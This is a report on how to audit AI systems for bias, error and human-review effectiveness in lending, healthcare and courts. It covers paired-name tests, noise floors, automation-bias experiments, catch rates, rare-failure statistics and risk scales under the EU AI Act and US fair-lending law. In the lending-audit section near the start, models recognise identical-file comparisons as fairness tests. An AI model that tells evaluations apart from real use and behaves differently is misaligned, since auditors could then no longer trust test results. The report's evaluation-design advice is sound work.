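No published lending audit seems to cover the newest models of late 2026. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) comes closest. It tested three commercial models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. They gave ratings, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates.

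None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, about two would look significant by chance at a 5% threshold.

The result is encouraging, but it rests on only 12 basic profiles in each field. The researchers could rule out small effects more firmly in hiring than in lending. When the models ranked loan applicants, the test could have missed a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

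The design of a test can affect the results as much as the names do. Candidates at the top of a list gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to any the researchers measured for race. When the models ranked identical files under different names, they always returned a tie, and when prompted afterwards for the purpose of the request, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They almost never described it that way when the files also differed in quality. An assessor should therefore submit the two versions of a file separately and mix them with ordinary cases.

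A larger study of hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), compared older and newer models, using 24,024 pairs of CVs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, chose Black applicants 0.14 points more often, a difference that was not statistically significant. GLM-5.1, from April, chose Black applicants 1.60 points more often. Newer models may therefore have a small bias in the opposite direction, which an audit would miss if it tested only for bias against Black applicants.

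GPT-5.4-mini still gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total. Either the names affected its answers in ways that cancelled out, or the model would have changed some of them even if the names had stayed the same.

### Separating bias from random variation

To find out whether a different answer comes from the detail that was changed or from random variation, an assessor can run exactly the same version of a case several times. The share of answers that still change is called the noise floor.

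In November, Young and Matthews (2026) used this method in a medical study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* Doctors in the United States have long given patients from racial minorities less treatment for pain, and a model could learn the pattern from medical text. The researchers tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 invented cases, changing the patient's race and sex. Some versions stated race and sex directly, and others gave only a name.

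Ministral 3 14B, one of the smaller models, changed its answer about a strong opioid in 17.1% of repeated runs with an identical prompt. When the researchers also changed the patient's identity, the figure was 18.8%. Without the 17.1% noise floor for comparison, a reader might have attributed almost all of the 18.8% to bias.

None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main part of the study remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant when the researchers corrected within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. Nearly all the differences in estimated pain on the 50 cases written by clinicians were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

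The evidence on opioids is weaker. The data could not rule out differences of about 16 percentage points in how often some models offered an opioid, which would be a serious disparity in a hospital. The researchers also used only one style of prompt and mostly small or older models, so a hospital would still have to test its own system.

A trial version of the test failed because it included each patient's own pain rating. The models mostly copied that number, so they had almost no chance to treat patients differently. Before an assessor accepts a result of "no difference", it helps to plant a known bias in some of the answers and check that the analysis finds it.

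### When equally accurate models disagree

The choice of model affected responses to the pain cases far more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same white male patients, the share of responses with the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the configuration, so a patient's treatment could depend on which model the hospital bought.

The study does not show which of these models treated pain best, and some may be worse than others. But equally accurate models can also disagree, which is called predictive multiplicity. For example, suppose two models each decide 900 of 1,000 mortgage files correctly. They agree on every file if they are wrong about the same 100 people, but disagree on 200 files if none of their errors overlap. In the second case, 200 applicants would get a different decision if the bank switched models, even though the reported accuracy would be the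 same.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much similarly accurate models disagree about each person. A provider would train several versions of a model, for example with different settings or samples of data, and keep those with similar accuracy. It would then tell the deployer how much they disagree on each case, and the deployer could send the disputed cases for human review.

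They argue that the EU's AI Act supports this because it requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. The Act also mentions groups of persons in this context, so a regulator might accept group figures instead.

A bank that buys a language model cannot retrain it, but it can check the model's answer by running the same loan application through two or three models of similar accuracy, or by rewording the prompt. If the answers conflict, a loan officer should decide without seeing any of them. Matching answers are weaker evidence of a correct decision than they seem, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

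Predictive multiplicity can also make a system fairer without making it less accurate. If several models predict repayment equally well, a bank can choose the one with the smallest unexplained gap between groups.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results in US law

US law distinguishes between two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally basing a decision on a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, as when a bank charges women more because they are women. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, a bank that refuses every mortgage under $100,000 applies the same rule to everyone, but may shut out buyers in poorer, mostly Black neighbourhoods.

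Two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, apply to mortgages. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, explain that US courts have read each law as banning both kinds of discrimination.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule issued on 22 April 2026 states this position and removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Act. The rule's effective date was 21 July.

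Disparate treatment remains illegal. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also ended disparate-impact enforcement.

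The new reading may not last, because it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to stop the changes, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case. The rule interprets only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it does not by itself end disparate-impact claims about home loans under the Fair Housing Act.

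A paired test that changes only the name comes closest to evidence of unequal treatment, because only the name can explain a consistent gap. It is unsettled whether a court would call a model's behaviour intentional, but a bank that knew of the gap and kept using the model would find it hard to deny intent. A gap between neighbourhoods is harder to classify, because neighbourhood is not a protected characteristic but may stand in for race.

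Agarwal and colleagues note that Regulation B separately requires a lender to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and that a reference to its internal standards is not enough. Giving "Other" as a reason without explanation comes close to breaking this rule. Citing a credit history that the model never saw may be worse, because the applicant could spend a year repairing something that didn't affect the decision. The loan officer should check every drafted reason against the file before the letter goes out.

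### When a difference is justified

A gap in approval rates does not prove discrimination. In a disparate-impact case, the person suing must first identify a policy that causes a significant difference between groups. The lender must then show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a legitimate purpose for differences in lending outcomes. A lender cannot defend charging a group higher prices by showing that the group has fewer lenders to choose from.

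For example, a bank may approve 80% of applicants from one group and 70% from another. If the gap disappears among applicants who are equally likely to repay, the difference is justified in this legal sense, though the history behind the groups' unequal incomes may still be unfair. The bank has no such defence if the gap remains or comes from a rule that does not help predict repayment.

This comparison depends on accurate estimates of risk. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 on a US online platform, where ordinary statistical software set the terms without data on race or sex. If the software had priced risk correctly, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. But loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

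The platform had therefore charged women too much relative to their risk, and Black borrowers too little. The researchers did not have the lender's own risk score, but a model they trained on the same data made the same errors. They had to infer race and sex from names and addresses, which makes the figures less exact.

A paired test would have missed this problem. The software did not receive applicants' sex, so changing it would not have affected the result, yet women still paid too much. The bank also needs to compare predicted with actual defaults in each group, which it can do using data it withholds from the model.

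Correcting the error is harder than finding it. The researchers could remove it by adding race and sex to the risk model, but a lender that did so would break the law against unequal treatment. It is safer to look for better neutral information, such as a longer payment history, or for an equally accurate model without the error.

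## Measuring what people do with the model's output

Tests of accuracy and fairness measure the model's drafts, but a mortgage applicant receives the bank's decision, which also depends on what the loan officer does with the draft. If a person decides how to use the model's output, the assessor needs to test the person and the model together.

How well people will perform with a model is hard to predict from tests of each alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

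### Four study designs

| Design | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | People work on prepared cases with known answers | How they behave when they are busy and the consequences are real |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the model | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |
| Silent running | The model handles live cases, but staff don't see its output | How staff would react to the output |
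| Staged introduction | A few people use the model under close supervision, then more | What would have happened without the model |

The designs can overlap, since a laboratory study can also assign people at random. They suit different stages. An electricity utility could run its control-room assistant through a winter without showing operators its output, then compare each ranked list of alarms with what the operators did. The utility would learn, without putting anyone at risk, whether the list falls behind in a storm, but not whether operators stop reading the plain alarm log once they have a ranked one.

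Google took the staged approach with a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment. Ninety-eight patients of a Boston clinic used it up to five days before their visits, while doctors monitored the conversations live, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six.

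Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. In a national service with 30,000 conversations a day, that would mean up to about 900 stops daily. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The results justify running a larger supervised stage, but not removing the doctors.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

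The best evidence on patients who use a chatbot by themselves comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they had considered and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

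Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. Each group produced 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in no more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and named a relevant condition more often, in 47% of cases according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

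The transcripts show that the loss happened in two places.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

Some of the loss occurred before the model gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those 16. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap. A benchmark case is already a tidy clinical description, which a doctor normally has to draw out of the patient.

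The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

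Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on exam questions, while participants identified the condition less than 20% of the time. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on each scenario had no relationship to those of real people. A health service therefore cannot test a model on simulated patients instead of recruiting real ones.

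The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more or less carefully than they did. The models date from 2024, and the data from August to October of that year. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss but not necessarily the second.

No one seems to have published a replication with the models of late 2026. At the end of November, Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, still described the work as the largest user study of its kind. A Chinese trial comparing DeepSeek with a search engine enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, but its results do not appear to have been published. Another trial, listed in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted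 Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is testing whether a more structured interface helps people share their symptoms and interpret the advice.

### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians can supply the medical knowledge that patients lack. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses an assistant called AI Consult, which reads what a clinician enters in the patient's record and comments automatically. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma.

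*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda introduced the tool in stages, starting with a first version in February 2024. Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found some improvements in care, but also found that the tool needed to interrupt clinicians at the right moments without wearing them out with alerts. A second version followed in January 2025.

Penda and OpenAI then studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the second version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Those figures don't establish that patients recovered any better.

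*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured what happened to the patients. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant, which ran on the May 2025 version of GPT-4o. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer could apply what they had learned from the tool to patients they saw without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

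Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the assistant may have prevented a few failures or none. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the assisted group.

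The trial found no sign that the assistant harmed patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they learned, which would make any real effect look smaller.

A separate part of the trial, covering 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts, showed that reviewers can fail by ignoring a model as well as by trusting it too much. Experts rated 91.8% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged that the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts were rated lower than mostly safe and appropriate,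 so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice.

### How strong automation bias can be

The best way to measure automation bias is to give people wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

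| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion, although they could see the image themselves. The AI product was fictitious, so the experiment measured the effect of the label "AI" more than the effect of any particular system.

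Training does not seem to remove the problem. In the summer of 2025, a trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, they could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases, and the trial randomly assigned them either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious planted errors. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult it. The group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

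Showing sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then showed them the answer and citations from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025. The physicians judged whether the citations supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own.

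The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 cases where one did.

These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so those inclined to believe the assistant may have been more likely to call a citation supportive. Still, a bank should expect its staff to accept a draft refusal more readily when it quotes a line from the applicant's payslip, even if the line is irrelevant.

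### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure its own reviewers in much the same way. For the mortgage assistant, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect mistakes that the model really made in earlier tests, such as a misread tax return, and sort them by severity.
2. Put them into drafts for closed files, and mix these with ordinary work.
3. Tell loan officers that the bank runs such tests, but not when or in which files.
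4. Block every letter from a test file, so that no planted error reaches an applicant.
5. Count how many planted errors the officers correct, and how many correct drafts they make worse.

The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers correct. If officers correct 30 of 50, the rate is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. The real range is wider if only a few officers take part, because one careless person can account for many of the misses.

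Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. Researchers often plant many to save time. For example, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial designed so that three of six cases contained an error. An officer who finds a mistake in every second file will soon be suspicious of all of them. At a realistic rate of 4%, planting 50 errors takes 1,250 files, so a bank may need to spread the test over several weeks.

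An error should count as caught only when someone acts on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They disagreed with 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They revised their own ratings at similarly low rates after planted errors (21%) and correct ratings (17%), so they often recognised a problem without acting on it.

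*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements. A court would want to know how often its judges miss omissions before relying on them to notice that a summary leaves out a withdrawn statement. It can find out by deleting such facts from summaries of closed cases and having the judges review them.

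### What a catch rate does to the risk

If a model errs in a share e of cases and reviewers catch a share c of those errors, the share of cases with an uncaught error is e × (1 − c). Suppose the mortgage assistant errs in 4% of drafts and loan officers catch 60% of the errors, so 1.6% of drafts have an uncaught error. If the bank then doubles the number of files per officer and the catch rate halves to 30%, that share rises to 2.8%.

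| Per 1,000 drafts | Normal workload | Double workload |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 40 | 40 |
| Caught by officers | 24 | 12 |
| Get through | 16 (1.6%) | 28 (2.8%) |

The number of wrong decisions rises by 75%. To bring the rate back to 1.6% without hiring anyone, the bank would need a model that makes errors in about 2.3% of drafts instead of 4%. If the model's error rate stayed at 4% and reviewers caught errors at the rates found in the test on patient messages, between 2.7% and 3% of drafts would get through with errors.

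Officers can also spoil correct drafts. If they wrongly change a share w of them, the total becomes:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

With the normal workload and w at 1%, the error rate after review is 1.6% + 0.96%, or about 2.6%. If w rises above 2.5%, review introduces more errors than it removes. Review could still be worthwhile if the officers prevent wrongful refusals and their own mistakes are minor.

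A reviewer may have a good reason not to check everything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model as the reviewer of short financial reports. Each look at a line of the accounts took 3 minutes, and each missed error added 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if the error rate is above 27 / 600, or 4.5%. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one look, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

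People may not behave like this reviewer, but they face the same trade-off. If the mortgage assistant errs in 4% of drafts, an officer working with the same figures would save time by skipping the full check. But if a missed error is counted as a loss of 100 hours, because the applicant could lose a house, a full check is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.45%. As a model improves, officers find fewer mistakes and have less reason to look, so the bank may have to require checks that seem pointless to them.

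### Does human review make a use low risk?

Organisations often argue that a use is low risk because a person makes the final decision, and there is some evidence for this. The physicians in the dermatology study corrected nearly five wrong answers for each right one they abandoned, and the Kenyan officers wrote better treatment plans. But both studies compared people who had a model with people who did not, so they show that a model can help clinicians without establishing that it is safe when a clinician makes the final decision.

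Testing the second claim requires comparing the reviewed answers with those of the model alone. Figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that the assistant was right on about 87.5% of the 192 dermatology questions that three physicians rated. The physicians' final answers across the whole study were right 82.6% of the time. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but there is no sign that review made the answers more accurate overall.

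This doesn't mean a hospital should remove the physicians. The assistant received complete, well-written questions, and somebody has to examine a real patient before anyone can write such a question. A physician might also add several harmless mistakes but catch the rare one that would kill someone. The share of serious errors that physicians catch would show that benefit.

Having a reviewer is weak evidence of low risk. If the model has a 4% error rate, a bank where an officer signs every letter could get almost none of its decisions wrong, or almost 4%, depending on what the officer does before signing. The EU's refusal to lower a system's risk class on the basis of human review therefore seems sensible. A measured catch rate is much better evidence, as long as the bank measured it under its officers' actual workload.

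### When review helps

Reviewers do best when they can check a model's output against something other than its own explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. It also finds that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A loan officer should therefore have the tax return open as well as the model's account of it.

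Answers to narrow questions that the documents settle are easier to review than a whole recommendation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on legal work of this kind. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond, so nobody on the other side will point out a mistake. In debt cases, a reviewer has to check details such as the balance, the date of the last payment and the debtor's address.

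An assistant that linked its findings to the documents raised the reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by over 25%. The reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance and 48% fewer about the address. That is a good result for a checklist, but it may not carry over to a judge reading a summary of a disputed case, where the important fact could be one that no checklist item covers.

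Reviewers also need enough time, the knowledge to recognise a mistake, and the authority to overrule the model without justifying every disagreement to a manager. Forming an opinion first may help, because it gives them something to compare with the output, but it isn't sufficient. The dermatology physicians had all written down their own answers first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct ones when a citation seemed to support the assistant.

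Results from doctors and court reviewers do not show how a bank's loan officers or a utility's operators will behave, so both organisations need to test their own staff. The bank can use closed loan files. The utility can replay a past storm in its training simulator, with the overheating transformer's alarm ranked eleventh on a screen that shows only the first ten. It should measure whether operators find the alarm and how long they take, because finding it after the transformer has burnt out is no use.

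## Combining probability and severity into a risk estimate

Tests of the model and its reviewers produce error rates, but an assessor must then use these to estimate how many people will be harmed and how badly. The EU's AI Act does not specify how to calculate risk from probability and severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, examine three choices this leaves open: which event the probability refers to, how to measure severity, and how to combine the two. Each choice can change a system's risk level even when the test results stay the same.

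### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a health service tests its triage chatbot on 600 urgent cases, and the chatbot recognises all of them as urgent. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A chatbot that misses one emergency in 1,000 would pass this test more than half the time.

To find out which rates the test rules out, the assessor asks how high the true miss rate p could be before a clean result became unlikely. The chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

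(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a model misses no emergencies in a test on urgent cases, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate at about 3 divided by the number of cases. The rule works well for samples of more than about 30. With 600 cases, the limit is about 0.5%. If a service handles 100,000 conversations a year and 2% of them are urgent, a miss rate at that limit would mean about 10 missed emergencies among the 2,000 urgent conversations.

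Other ways of estimating the rate give lower figures. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it with the data. The one in the table starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely.

| Estimate from 600 cases with no misses | Miss rate | Missed emergencies a year |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0% | 0 |
| Bayesian average | 0.17% | 3.3 |
| Upper limit from the rule of three | 0.5% | 10 |

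Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. They also warn that using the observed rate gives providers an incentive to collect little data, because a provider that has seen no failures can report a probability of zero. Using the upper limit removes this incentive, because after only 60 cases without a failure it would still be 5%, or 100 missed emergencies a year.

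Lowering the limit to one missed emergency a year would require 6,000 urgent cases without a miss. Collecting that many from the service's ordinary traffic would take 300,000 conversations, or three years' worth.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an assessor's mind. With 520 test prompts, a result of no failures is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. A clean test of this size is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones.

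One way to estimate how often rare failures happen is to make them common enough to count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes altering a model's output probabilities so that it fails more often, then calculating the original failure rate from the higher one. A health service that rents its chatbot probably lacks the necessary access to the model, but the provider may have it.

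### How the choice of event changes the risk level

Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to show why it matters which event a probability describes. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past. It could also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

The chatbot's miss rate is just as ambiguous. The table assumes that the true rate is at the upper limit of 0.5%.

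| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given conversation ends in a missed emergency | 0.01% |
| A given urgent conversation ends in a missed emergency | 0.5% |
| The chatbot misses at least one emergency on a given day | 2.7% |
| The chatbot misses at least one emergency in a year | Over 99.99% |

Suppose the health service's scale for severe harms treats probabilities below 0.1% as low risk, those from 0.1% to 10% as medium and anything higher as high. The same chatbot would then be rated low risk per conversation, medium risk per urgent conversation or per day, and high risk per year.

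A provider that wants the lowest class can report the figure per conversation. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking". It is hard to police because the provider has said nothing false. The provider could also halve the figure by having the chatbot answer another 100,000 questions a year about opening hours, although the same ten patients would still be harmed.

The yearly probability of at least one missed emergency is close to 100% for any large service, so it barely distinguishes a chatbot that misses 10 emergencies a year from one that misses 1,000. It is more useful to report the expected number of missed emergencies, together with the share of urgent conversations in which the chatbot misses the emergency, which is the risk a patient in an emergency faces.

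Because providers often assess their own systems, whoever sets the risk scale should also specify the event before anyone runs the tests.

### When test cases differ from real ones

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the chatbot will handle. It accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for test cases that are easier than real ones.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots with messages based on 112 written cases. Each message had to contain all the clinical facts needed to choose the right level of urgency. This is a reasonable test of medical judgement, but people often leave facts out, as the study of UK adults using medical chatbots found.

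Suppose 20% of urgent patients leave out the decisive symptom, and the chatbot misses 10% of those emergencies. These patients alone bring the miss rate to 2%, or 40 missed emergencies a year, which is four times the upper limit from the test. The chatbot could still score 600 out of 600 if every test case included the decisive symptom.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 600 cases are 60 stories in ten wordings each, the chatbot will probably treat all the versions of a story alike. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 60 independent cases, and the upper limit is 5%.

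Real patient records avoid some of these problems. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models from 2025 on 39,375 cases from a Greek hospital. The two best models gave the same urgency level as the hospital's physicians in 61.7% of cases. But everyone in those records had already gone to hospital, while a triage chatbot also has to recognise an emergency in someone who is thinking of staying at home.

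A finding of no failures also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for them. For medical trials that report no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. A health service that monitors a chatbot only by counting complaints will miss patients who died or who never connected their injury with the chatbot's advice.

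### Measuring how much a model's answers vary

A model can answer the same message differently the next time, so one run per case may not be enough. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose measuring the whole spread of a model's responses:

1. Fix the model, the request and the settings.
2. Run the request many times, each time in a new session.
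3. Group the answers that mean the same thing and calculate each group's share.
4. Reword the request or add information, and repeat the runs.
5. Compare the two sets of shares.

One measure of the change is the total variation distance. If pᵢ is the share of answer i before the rewording and qᵢ is its share afterwards, the distance is:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance between two sets of answers is 0 if each answer has the same share of runs in both, and 1 if the sets have no answers in common. Suppose a calm message about chest pain gets "call an ambulance" in 97 of 100 runs and "see a doctor today" in 3. A rambling version gets the same answers in 88 and 9 runs, and "wait" in the other 3. The distance is half the sum of the differences in shares, or ½ × (0.09 + 0.06 + 0.03) = 0.09.

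The distance does not show whether a change is dangerous, because a chatbot that became more cautious could also score 0.09. The assessor therefore needs to look separately at the share of harmful answers, which here rose from 0 to 3% for "wait" alone.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried the method on a lending task with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The borrower earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year on debts and had missed no payments. The request included the rules for classifying borrowers, under which debt payments of 30 to 50% of income meant medium risk. This borrower's share was 40%, so the correct answer was medium.

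Five versions of the request were run 100 times each at three levels of randomness. The results depended strongly on the wording, and when the model was wrong, it classified the borrower as high risk. Asking the model to review the debt ratio did not solve the problem.

In response to one version, the model sometimes began with "High risk" and corrected itself further down. The answers to that version were all right only if the researchers counted the final classification rather than the first. A bank should count answers the way its own software reads them, because a program that takes only the first line would record the wrong class in those cases.

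This method can also miss rare answers. If 100 runs produce no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The runs also test only one request, so they do not show how the chatbot would respond to a different patient. The method is most useful alongside a larger test with many different cases, for checking whether a new wording or safeguard changes the model's behaviour.

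### Whether harm to rights can go on a scale

Doctors can measure how badly a stroke has disabled someone, but it is harder to judge the severity of the harm when a one-sided case summary weakens a defendant's right to a fair trial. Gasiola and colleagues point out that harm to rights can be invisible, that people value the same thing differently, and that an assessor may have to trace effects across millions of people.

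Money is the usual unit for comparing different kinds of harm, and courts sometimes award it for violations of rights. An EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data was unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But in its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

Some legal scholars object to measuring harm to fundamental rights at all. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes a rights-based approach under which an organisation either violates a right or does not. Mireille Hildebrandt, who defends this approach, argues that a violation needs no proof of harm. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave stress that rights rest on human dignity and are not tangible objects. Another, more practical objection is that assessors tend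 to measure what is easy to count, such as lost money or physical injury, and neglect privacy and free expression.

Malgieri and Santos accept much of this criticism but note that EU laws require organisations to assess the severity of risks to rights, which a yes-or-no test cannot do. They propose measuring interference with a right, because interference comes in degrees even when it causes no measurable damage. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, filming them there is worse, and filming them in their living room is worse still. The EU's Court of Justice already refers to the "seriousness" of an interference.

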